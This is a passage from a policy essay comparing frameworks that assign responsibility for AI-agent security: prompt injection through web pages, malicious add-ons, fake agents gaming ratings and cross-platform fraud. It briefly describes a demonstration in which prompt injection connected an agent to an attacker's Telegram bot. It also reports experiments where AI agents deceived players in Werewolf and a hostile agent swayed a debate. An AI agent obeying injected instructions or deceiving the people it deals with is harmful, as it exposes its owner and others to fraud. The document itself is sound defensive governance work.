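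Public enforcement should lead here even though it is slow, because only the state can compel all the companies to cooperate and then punish the malicious agent's owner. Marketplaces and payment companies have to support it by sharing complaints and freezing suspicious payments until investigators can act. The law could require both, since a marketplace has little reason to protect its rivals' customers.

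Much of what this would require is missing. Reid and colleagues point out that no operator can stop agents across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted other firms' business. People who run their own agents also have no widely trusted body to issue them with identities. Websites once had a similar problem with the certificates needed for secure connections, and Let's Encrypt helped solve it by issuing them automatically for free. Reid and colleagues suggest a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but say none has done so.

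The most likely failure is that the money leaves the country before anyone combines the complaints. A faster system could make the opposite mistake and shut an honest seller out of ten marketplaces because of one false report. Freezes should therefore expire after a few days unless investigators find more evidence, and the seller should be able to appeal to someone independent of the marketplaces.

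### How two published frameworks divide the work

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum divided responsibility for agent security among five groups. Developers work on making agents resist prompt injection and on safeguarding memory and tools. Firms that deploy agents provide sandboxes, access limits, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. Suppliers of tools and of the software around the model also share responsibility, and users decide how much access to grant. Outside sites, such as merchants' sites, may be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do.

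In August, Reid and colleagues published a framework that starts from who governs the agents. When one organisation runs them all, it controls every safeguard. When several organisations share a platform, each safeguards its own agents, and the platform's rules and infrastructure cover their dealings with one another. In open environments, an organisation can still restrict its own agents, but most other protections depend on shared standards and public infrastructure.

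| Threat | Lead under the five questions | Frontier Model Forum | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a web page | The agent | Developers, deployers and users | The organisation deploying the agent |
| Malicious add-on | The registry | Mainly developers and deployers, using vetted directories | Publishers and registries, with checks by deployers |
| Fake agents that sway ratings | The marketplace | No specific assignment | Shared identity and reputation systems |
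| Fraud across platforms | The state, with platforms freezing payments | No specific assignment | No existing body can coordinate a response |

All three approaches make the agent's own side responsible for defending against hidden instructions on the open web. They differ more on add-ons. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories that developers can offer their customers, who can still add other tools. That works for a company with one main supplier. But a public registry serves agents from many developers, and none of them can check it on behalf of the rest, so the registry's operator has to be responsible for checking it.

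The larger disagreement, over fake agents and fraud, comes mostly from the documents' different scopes. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on agents that people deploy for harmless purposes, and treats criminals who use agents for cyberattacks as a separate problem. An honest owner wants safeguards to work, so it makes sense to give that owner and the developer most of the responsibility. That arrangement would fail against a seller who removes his agent's safeguards to cheat.

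Reid and colleagues go further by considering hostile strangers and fake identities. But they leave out cases where a human owner breaks rules he agreed to follow, and they make no policy recommendations. So, unsurprisingly, neither document gives police or courts a leading role. The case for giving them that role is much stronger once the threats include an owner who lies about his identity and keeps the money.

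Another difference is that the August framework sorts deployments, whereas the five questions sort threats. An agent can move between environments during one errand. For example, a seller's agent might suggest finishing a sale on the messaging service Telegram, where the marketplace can no longer hold the payment. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection to connect an OpenClaw agent to an attacker's Telegram bot. If an owner had classified her agent as working on a supervised platform, that classification would be wrong once the agent connected to Telegram. She could reduce this risk by allowing her agent to pay only through the marketplace.

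### Agents that never join a platform

Some agents run on their owners' computers and never register anywhere, so no platform can inspect or remove them. Ansari notes that controls applied through platforms become less effective when people run models themselves. Retraining can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it may remain.

Such an agent may still depend on an email provider, web host or payment company, which can check customers and close accounts without knowing that an agent is involved. These companies may be too slow to stop an agent that plants instructions or attacks computers directly, so potential victims still need their own permission limits and sandboxes.

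Anyone who deals with an unregistered agent should limit what it can do instead of trying to judge whether it is trustworthy. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on Werewolf, a game in which players try to find a hidden enemy. AI agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A marketplace could let unidentified agents read its listings but require a deposit before they sell anything. This would also let honest people browse anonymously.

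Honest owners of unregistered agents miss out on the protection a platform gives its members. Software developers can help by shipping agents with safe default settings. Registries and marketplaces could also publish their lists of known malicious add-ons and web pages, since sharing an existing list takes little extra work, but attackers could then check the lists to see which of their attacks had been discovered.

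These owners can also volunteer some identification. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents identify themselves in their requests to websites and carry credentials that others can verify. Attackers won't use such a scheme honestly, but it could help well-behaved agents get better access. Websites should be careful about treating a missing credential as evidence of bad intent while many ordinary agents lack one.
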